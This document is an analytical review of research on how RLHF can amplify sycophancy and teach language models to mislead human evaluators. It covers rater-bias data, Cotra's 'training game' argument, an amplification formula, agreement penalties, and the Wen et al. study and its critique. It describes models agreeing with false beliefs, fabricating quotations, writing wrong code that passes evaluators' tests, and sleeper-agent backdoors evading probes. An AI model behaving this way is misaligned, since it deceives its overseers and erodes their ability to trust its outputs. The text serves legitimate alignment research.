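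Agreeing with the user can also earn approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe the answers in each pair in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

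Raters might choose an agreeable answer because they like agreement, or because they don't realize that the user is wrong. Another of the paper's experiments tested whether raters can recognize the truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The researchers had used a reward model to pick the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the persuasive answers did not flatter them. They could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

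The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 was trained partly on human comparisons like these. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive wrong answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers then drew 4,096 answers for each misconception from a model they had instructed to agree with users, and kept the one this reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% when a judge that always prefers the truth made the selection.

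More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is smaller and less uniform than earlier work might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreeing with a user who is right is not an error, so an average over all users can overstate how much a policy could exploit this preference. The pressure to agree also varied with the topic, the user's openness, and the annotation process.

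A rater's mood or tiredness could add to these errors, but there is less evidence for this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a hypothesis with five testable predictions, a method for auditing public models, and a plan for a pilot study, but it reports no data. In its model, the recorded preference is an average over the states that raters were in, so a shift that many raters share acts like any other systematic error. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem, because people who work under the same conditions may change in the same way. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who review harmful content, not people who rank answers.

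*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts notice an AI system's mistakes by planting errors in some of its ratings of teaching videos. Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Even when they recognized a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

If a developer trained such a system on these experts' approval, the experts would miss about 71% of ratings that were two points off. The researchers chose these errors, however, and a trained policy would make different ones. Training would favour the kinds of errors that experts miss, so a 44% catch rate could be too high for a policy trained on their judgments.

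### Why training might favour predicting the raters

A model that can predict where raters are wrong can earn more reward than an honest one by telling them what they already believe in those cases and giving the honest answer everywhere else. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) makes this argument about a hypothetical powerful system that learns from human feedback on many difficult tasks. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for lying about this than for saying so.

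Suppose raters approve one answer to each question and are wrong about 2% of the questions. A policy that always tells the truth gets approval 98% of the time, while one that perfectly predicts which answers raters will approve, and gives those answers, gets approval every time. Better raters narrow this gap but do not reverse it. Even if raters never made mistakes, both policies would always get approval, so the ratings would give no reason to prefer the honest one. Cotra adds that more thoughtful raters have biases of their own, which a capable model could learn to exploit.

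A model can do this only if it knows more than its raters about some questions, and enough about the raters to predict their mistakes. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". In the comments on the essay, she says that this is a claim about behaviour and that she is agnostic about what such a model would value. She also argues in the essay that these systems would eventually try to seize control from people. That conclusion depends on further assumptions about how they would behave once in use, which the argument about raters does not require.

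One reply is that honesty may be simpler to learn, because an honest model can state what it believes, while a model that predicts raters also has to keep track of what the raters believe. Cotra accepts that this might be enough to favor honesty if both strategies earned almost the same reward, but she expects people's blind spots to make the difference in reward too large. She notes that most people find lying difficult but rarely stand to gain much from it, and that those who do, such as undercover agents, often manage to lie successfully.

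A related reply is that a model might develop a lasting aversion to tricks early in training, when its attempts are clumsy and raters catch them. Cotra doubts such an aversion would survive consistent rewards for deception. She also thinks the model could already have learned a great deal about its own training from the text it was trained on before any human feedback began.

Raters may also reward dishonesty too rarely for it to matter. A commenter, Not Relevant, asked how often this happens and argued that if habits that please people already earn a high reward, there is only weak pressure to start pursuing reward for its own sake. Cotra replied that the pressure is continuous, because in almost every complex task a model could do slightly better by playing to raters' biases or covering up small flaws. Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing" but still wondered whether training would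 replace the model's existing habits or just add to them.

A policy can pick up such habits without most of what Cotra's argument requires. It can learn to sound more confident, or to discard error messages, without knowing anything about its raters, as long as outputs that do so get higher ratings. The point about simplicity matters little here, because a confident tone does not require a second set of beliefs. The point about rarity matters more, since raters in Sharma and colleagues' data also favoured truthful answers, and the later analysis found that the pressure to agree was concentrated in particular kinds of conversation. The harm such limited errors can do depends on how much training amplifies a small difference in ratings.

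## How optimization enlarges a small bias in human ratings

Suppose a user reveals a false belief while asking a question. The starting model agrees with the belief in 10% of its answers and corrects it in the other 90%. Raters who compare an agreeable answer with a correction prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the reward model learns this gap, and gives all agreeable answers one score and all corrections another, the exact solution for the trained policy gives these shares:

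| β | Factor by which the odds of agreeing rise | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 55 | 86% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. Each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and these increases compound quickly.

Values of β this large occur in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty weight of 0.02, which is β = 50 in the notation used here. The comparison is loose because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and because training may stop well short of the exact solution.

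Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without a drift penalty, a 51% preference would produce the same answer every time, even if the reward model represented the raters perfectly. To protect minority opinions, they propose a different penalty that makes the policy give each answer as often as raters prefer it. This works well when a user asks for a drink suggestion, since some people prefer coffee and others tea. But if 55% of raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correction, such a policy would endorse the user's mistake 55% of the time.

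### The covariance formula

Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia worked out the general rule behind these numbers in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied, which excludes mistakes the model would make anyway.

In the exact solution, training multiplies each output's starting probability by a weight, exp(β × r̂)/Z. Z is the average of exp(β × r̂) over the starting policy's outputs, so the weights average 1.

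Let g be any bounded measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in its average:

E_π(g) − E_π₀(g) = Cov_π₀(g, exp(β × r̂)) / Z.

The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if outputs with a high g also tend to have a high exp(β × r̂). The formula follows because the new average of g is the old average of the product of g and the weight, and subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

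A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. The formula applies to any behaviour, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses similar reasoning for biases caused by a rater's condition during a session.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let p be the share of the starting model's outputs that show it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × r̂) among those outputs, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

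change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

In the 55% example at β = 10, with corrections scored at 0, m₁ is 7.44, m₀ is 1 and Z is 0.1 × 7.44 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64. The share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 6.44 / 1.64 = 0.35, from 10% to 45%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues write that a model with such firm knowledge shows practically no amplification, but this holds only at low β. If 0.1% of initial answers were agreeable, their share would rise to 0.7% at β = 10, 5% at β = 20 and 29% at β = 30.

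### Weak pressure, strong pressure and best-of-n

When β is small, exp(β × r̂) is approximately 1 + β × r̂, and the formula becomes simpler. The change in g is then about β × Cov_π₀(g, r̂). For a yes-or-no behaviour, this equals

β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the behaviour − mean reward without it).

Agreement therefore increases under weak optimization pressure if agreeable answers have the higher average reward. For the 55% example, the approximation predicts a rise of 1.8 percentage points at β = 1, close to the true 2.0. At β = 10, it predicts 18 points, about half the true rise.

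Under strong optimization pressure, the share of each type of answer depends on its highest rewards rather than its average, which can reverse the effect of light training. Suppose every agreeable answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Agreeable answers have the higher average, so light training makes them more common, raising their share from 10% to 20% at β = 1. By β = 3, the few excellent corrections make up most answers, and the agreeable share is below 3%.

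The reverse can also happen when corrections score better on average but a few agreeable answers score highest of all. A developer who checks a lightly trained policy would then see agreement falling and could miss the rise that comes with more training.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting policy's outputs whose reward is no higher than that of the output in question. If no two outputs tie, the change in g is

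n × Cov_π₀(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

Real training only approximates the exponential solution, but this formula describes best-of-n exactly. U depends only on how outputs rank, so the size of the reward gap no longer matters. If every agreeable answer outranks every correction, best-of-n returns an agreeable answer whenever at least one of the n draws is agreeable. If 10% of answers are agreeable at the start, that happens 47% of the time for n = 6 and 97% for n = 32. The figures would be the same if raters preferred agreeable answers only 51% of the time and the reward model learned that preference exactly. But training at β = 10 on the same preference would raise the share of agreeable answers only from 10% to 14%.

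### Why a majority preference is not enough

The gap in mean reward depends on how raters judge mixed pairs, which consist of one agreeable answer and one correction. Comparing two agreeable answers, or two corrections, gives no information about the gap between the groups. Shapira and colleagues summarize the mixed pairs with a bias statistic. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeable answer in a given pair, then

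B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P)),

with both answers drawn from the starting policy. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the gap in mean reward. In the 55% example, B is 0.20.

B can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeable answer most of the time, because a few very lopsided losses can pull the average log-odds below zero. Suppose 90% of agreeable answers are ordinary and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Raters then prefer the agreeable answer in about 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Agreeable answers therefore have a lower average reward than corrections, and very light training makes them less common.

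In this case the sign of B poorly predicts the effect of stronger training. Agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 10 its share has risen from 10% to 85%, because training has shifted from the absurd answers to the ordinary agreeable ones. To predict the effect of strong training, a developer would need to know how raters judge the best answers of each kind.

B is also less reliable if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted gap in mean reward is −0.07. No set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences in this case because they form a cycle: raters usually prefer one agreeable answer to one correction, that correction to another, and the second correction to the agreeable answer.

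They also proved that the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities involved lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and B = 0.20, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points.

B measures a bias toward siding with whoever is asking. B can be positive for users on both sides of an issue, so including equal numbers from each side in the training data would not remove the bias.

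### Rater bias or reward model error

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. If Bradley–Terry also holds, r̂ matches H apart from a constant, so any reward for agreement must come from the ratings. Shapira and colleagues therefore describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. For a real system, that conclusion needs separate evidence, because a reward model fitted to limited data also makes its own errors.

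A test of how often real reward models favour agreement used factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA, with added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user doubted the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

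The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so on most prompts the reward favoured correcting the user. The agreeing answers' share was slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer, and it was similar for all three reward models.

Next the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to answers from a different model. As n grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This result was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. Still, the gap measured on one model's answers under special instructions predicted the drift in another model's answers. The second model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before. This comparison pooled all prompts, so it doesn't test whether the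 sign of the gap predicts the effect of training.

The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because instructions to support the user probably also produce a more encouraging tone, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some prompts also fit the definition of sycophancy poorly. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

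No humans rated these answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a reward model favours agreement because its raters did or because it generalized badly from their choices.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Their reward models scored the same pairs. People and the four reward models preferred the more flattering answer about half the time, so neither group favored flattery overall. Language models acting as judges preferred it 75–85% of the time. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so the result may not extend to prompts that contain factual mistakes.

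Their results for jargon come closer to the 55% example. The researchers examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. But on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time, and they preferred jargon much more often than people did. Perhaps better answers in the training data tended to contain more jargon, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. That would be extrapolation error, which fresh labels on jargon-heavy answers can correct.

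Newer reward models still clearly tend to favor agreement with users' factual mistakes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases, a change that lack of knowledge does not explain. Here too, it is unclear whether the tendency began with the raters.

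### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts that contain a false belief, training uses r̂ − λ × A in place of r̂, with

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀).

In the 55% example, λ is 0.20 at every β. The penalty cancels the reward gap, and the share of agreeable answers stays at 10%.

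Many policies would keep agreement at or below its initial level. The researchers proved that this penalty produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds among agreeable answers or among corrections, and it doesn't reduce agreement below the starting level. Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, so they suggest a single λ that keeps average agreement steady, which still allows agreement to rise on some prompts.

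Some experimental evidence supports penalties of this form. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a reward model's internal activations as input, to score answers for sycophancy. They then had a language model give feedback on 300 poems and told it whether the user liked or disliked each one. Under best-of-n with the ordinary reward, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion as n rose towards 32. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, this dependence decreased as n rose. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own version of the penalty, so nobody knows how much of RLHF's benefit it would preserve in practice.

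The penalty works only as well as the detector that supplies A. An answer can endorse a belief indirectly through the facts it selects, and mild endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality. Training against an imperfect detector rewards whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle.

The formula also requires someone to know which users are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would discourage the policy from confirming what users get right. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the signal for agreement from reward models' activations, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

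Even an accurate penalty on one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues penalized a policy for long answers, and average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their initial levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The penalized policy's agreement with users did not change significantly.

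Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases. None had enough evidence to show that it removed the bias without introducing another. The researchers recommend measuring several biases at once, on outputs of the newly trained policy.

### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters may favour an agreeable answer because they like agreement or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to matter most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because the false belief is then the rater's own. They therefore conjecture that such ratings lead to more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings by independent people, but they have not tested this. One test would be to have each prompt's writer and an independent rater judge the same mixed pairs, and to check whether B is higher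 for the writers.

If the conjecture is right, independent raters would reduce the bias but not remove it, since they may still favour supportive answers and share common misconceptions. They also cannot be used when the feedback is users' reactions to their own conversations. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness in 2025 partly to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

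## Do models learn to mislead paid evaluators? The 2024 study and the challenge to it

The covariance formula predicts which habits training will strengthen, but only an experiment with people can show whether training makes wrong outputs harder to catch. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained language models on reading and programming tasks with known answers, and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators approved more of the trained models' outputs, although the models had become little more accurate, if at all. Other researchers later found serious faults in the training code, which probably explain much of the result on the reading task.

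### Intended and unintended misleading

Most earlier studies of misleading models used ones that researchers had deliberately created. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to deceive in order to get persuasive wrong answers for their test of misconceptions. Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appears in its prompt. Such models are useful for testing detectors, but they cannot show that misleading behaviour arises without anyone asking for it.

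Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry, and they looked for the unintended kind. Their definition of unintended sophistry has two conditions. The reward, training data and prompts must be innocuous, with nothing in them that steers the model towards misbehaviour, and the outputs must mislead people, not just a reward model. A simulated boat that circles to hit the same target repeatedly, instead of playing the game as intended, meets the first condition but not the second, because anyone watching can see the problem.

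"Unintended" here describes the developers' choices, not the model's goals. A model can mislead people in this sense without having any goal.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question came with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

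Both policies had 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers started from Meta's Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference solutions. They then trained the policies by reinforcement learning, with three different rewards:

- The general reward, for reading, came from a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
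- The task-specific reward, also for reading, came from a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier experiment, which had set no time limit.
- The programming reward was a fixed rule that gave 1 point to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, meaning those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

The researchers chose the programming rule because they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, and because students in the pilot had relied on a few simple tests. The rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

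People rated the policies' outputs only after training, when 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. The freelancers were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the students were experienced Python programmers. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a practice round.

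For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and had evaluators judge the outputs of both the starting policy and the trained one. Evaluators had 3 minutes per reading question, with the passage available, and 10 minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which policy had produced an output, and no one judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program.

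### Higher approval, flat accuracy

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at judging its answers. An unsure verdict did not count as approval, so being unsure about a right answer counted as an error.

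The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Training still may not have produced any new kind of error, because the rate would also rise if the policy wrote its most convincing wrong answers more often.

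Under their sampling method, each comparison included about 100 questions of this kind. If each output received one independent verdict, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore too large to attribute to chance alone, though their exact size is uncertain.

Most evaluators made more errors on the trained policy's outputs than on the starting policy's, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. The shares were 76%, 71% and 90% in the three cases, in the order of the table. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the test of this difference gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

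Evaluators also did not try less hard when judging the trained policy's outputs. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for answers from both policies. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. With the trained policy, they were also more often 100% confident that a wrong answer on the reading task was correct. On programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that such problems are hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

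### How wrong outputs became convincing

One reading question asked what might happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. Both policies chose the wrong answer, that publishers would gain funds. The starting policy offered a loose argument about savings and new submissions. The trained policy presented what looked like quotations, with figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason, although even a real gain for the national economy would not show that publishers would gain funds.

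The starting policy also invented evidence, but evaluators often found it nonsensical or irrelevant. Its arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. The trained policy argued for its chosen answer consistently, quoted real but misleading fragments of the passage, and made mistakes about cause and effect that were harder to spot.

The wrong programs changed in a similar way. In one problem, each person in a cinema queue has a 25, 50 or 100 rouble note to buy a 25 rouble ticket. The program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting policy's program looked one and two places back in the queue without checking that anyone was there, so an evaluator could see from that line alone that it might crash. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious weakness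 and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

Programs from the trained policy could pass the evaluators' tests while failing more of the full APPS test set than the starting policy's programs. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but only the starting policy's program failed the evaluator's first test. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on following the logic.

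Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests that people write. A simpler explanation is that a program that handles the two easiest tests will often handle other easy ones too, and evaluators with ten minutes tend to write easy tests. The policy could learn to write such programs without any information about the evaluators.

### A control and a failed detector

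To check whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose this time, which shows the training procedure could improve a policy when the reward was right. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before.

Evaluators became more confident when judging programs, and their confidence matched the truth better. On reading questions, they often answered that they were unsure, because rewarding the model for picking the right answer did not improve its argument for that answer. Part of the drop in false positives on that task may therefore reflect weaker arguments in general. The programming control gives clearer evidence that a reward for passing two easy tests produced the more convincing errors.

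Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe on the model's internal activations. An earlier linear probe had detected the sleeper agent's flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. They replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and searched for its best settings. The new probe also worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance on their own trained model.

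This failure does not show that the trained model hid its errors well. Researchers trained the sleeper agent to write bad code in response to a trigger, so its activations may differ clearly depending on whether the trigger is present. A model that writes a program for easy cases may have no internal sign that the program is wrong for a probe to detect.

Existing probes may also detect surface cues instead of deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on the evidence needed for claims about humanlike misbehaviour in AI, that deception probes often respond to cues such as high-stakes vocabulary or a villainous persona. A plausible program that fails on large inputs contains no such cues, so the probes may miss it.

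### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published the main challenge, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), in the blog track of the International Conference on Learning Representations. They had planned to extend the study to feedback from AI models, and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. They reproduced the expected pattern, in which the learned reward rose and accuracy slipped.

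But their trained models gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that reads the passage and answers the question should not favor one letter this heavily, so Chandna and colleagues examined the code.

They found that it cut each passage off after the first few hundred tokens, under a 482-token limit. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86–88% of questions. With the full passage, GPT-4o answered 92–95% of questions correctly, so its judgments were probably reliable enough for a rough estimate.

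Given these figures, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would be right only about 56–57% of the time, and the starting policy already scored about 52%. Accuracy on the reading task was therefore almost certain to stay flat, whatever the reward.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but never the passage. They could not check whether a quotation was real, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passage, so it learned what convincing arguments sound like.

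Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not disclose these conditions. The original paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the code included a shortened version there, so readers could hardly have worked out the real set-up from the list.

The programming task had milder problems. The study's code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly 30–35% of them, and it limited programs to the same length. The limit on programs favors dense code, since a longer program might lose its ending and fail. This could explain some of the drop in readability that Wen and colleagues observed, though the critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on programming.

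### The rerun and its limits

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 could not process such long texts, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original experiment had asked for the answer first. The new instructions described a checker that marks which quotations match the passage word for word.

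With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The training curves in their appendix run from 36% to 70%, with a temporary dip while the policy learned the required format. The learned reward now rose along with accuracy.

In a further run, the researchers tested how much of the change came from restoring the missing text. They kept the newer model and the new instructions, but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so restoring the text was what allowed the policy to learn the task.

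Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as the learned reward going up while accuracy goes down. By that definition, the same run showed no hacking even with both faults back in place, which conflicts with their claim that the hacking was entirely due to those faults. The newer model or the new instructions must have contributed to its absence, but the researchers did not test the two separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it disappeared after a change of model or a modest change in instructions.

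The critics' definition also differs from the original finding that people approved more outputs while accuracy stayed about the same. If the policy in this last run learned to argue more convincingly for its guesses, people might have approved more of them even though accuracy never fell. Only human judgments could show whether this happened, and the critics did not repeat the human study.

The corrected run also lacks human verdicts. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and nobody knows whether people would find them more convincing than before. The harm would at least be smaller. If evaluators approved 70% of wrong answers in both cases, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved would be 35% at 50% accuracy and about 20% at 72%.

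Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain the programming policy or retrain with the task-specific reward. Each reading run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, the most their academic budget allowed at one time. They see no reason the task-specific reward would avoid the same faults, since its reward model lacked the passage from the start. For programming, they checked only the starting model's accuracy and the effects of the length limits.

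### The original researchers' defence

The original researchers replied that they had chosen flawed rewards on purpose, to study what flawed supervision does to a model. They had not prompted or fine-tuned the policy to deceive anyone, and no reward explicitly favoured deception. In their view, the flaws in the rewards were different enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators that any misleading of people was still unintended, though they added that intention is a matter of degree.

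They defended the missing passage as a realistic simplification, since people with little time cannot check a long article against every answer. Earlier experiments on oversight had also withheld the text from judges. They defended the shortened passages on the grounds that popular training software truncates inputs, and companies without the computing power of the largest laboratories may have to accept this.

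The comparison with hurried people is partly fair, because someone reading at an ordinary speed can get through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But the study's evaluators could look up a quotation or search for a name, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Without such help, a reward model cannot penalize an invented quotation even in principle.

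The defence also fits poorly with how Wen and colleagues presented their work. The paper describes a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with earlier studies that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". A reader commented on the critique that other papers had cited the result as a natural case of misalignment rather than one researchers had constructed for study. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration".

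Both sides can be right about whether the behaviour was unintended, because they use the word differently. The researchers did not aim for deception, so it was unintended in the ordinary sense. But the definition also requires innocuous training conditions. On the reading task, the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could never recognize it. A competent developer who noticed this would fix it. The reading result therefore belongs somewhere between the sleeper agent and an ordinary product.

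### What survives of the result

The human measurements are sound. Faulty training code does not change the fact that blinded evaluators, paid for accuracy, accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained policies. The critique weakens the explanation for this result, and therefore any estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

The reading-task result is best understood as a case of hidden information, like the installation log in Lang and colleagues' model. It is useful because some real raters also judge work whose sources they cannot open, but it is poor evidence about pipelines where raters and reward models have the relevant text.

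The programming result is more convincing. The reward came from running the program on two tests, so computing it didn't require reading the problem, and in the control the same policy improved when the reward covered all the tests. The length limits may have made the code denser, but they don't easily explain why wrong programs passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Still, the researchers designed the reward to match a weakness they had observed in the same kind of evaluator. The experiment shows what happens when training rewards only what hurried reviewers check, but not how closely a reward fitted to real ratings would resemble the one used here.

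None of the three cases used fresh labels in training. The reward models and the programming rule were fixed before training began, so the policies optimized r̂, not H. The study shows that some tactics learned by optimizing r̂ also mislead people. Wen and colleagues consider misleading people harder than exploiting the training reward, because the policy observes that reward directly but never observes people's verdicts, so tactics learned from the reward must also work on people.

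Neither study tested the effect of fresh labels, which could have changed the outcome in either direction. Evaluators with the passage in front of them would have caught some of the invented quotations, and a refitted reward model would then have penalized those quotations, but those they missed would have kept their reward. On programs, evaluators who write three to five tests would have rejected some programs that pass only two, and training would have moved towards programs that pass five.

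The evidence also supports a claim about behaviour but not about motive. Gupta and colleagues, who include Fluri, distinguish claims about what a model does from claims about the effects and internal causes of that behaviour. The false positive rates show that the outputs misled people, but not that the policy had worked out the right answer and concealed it. For most reading questions, the policy had no way to find the right answer.

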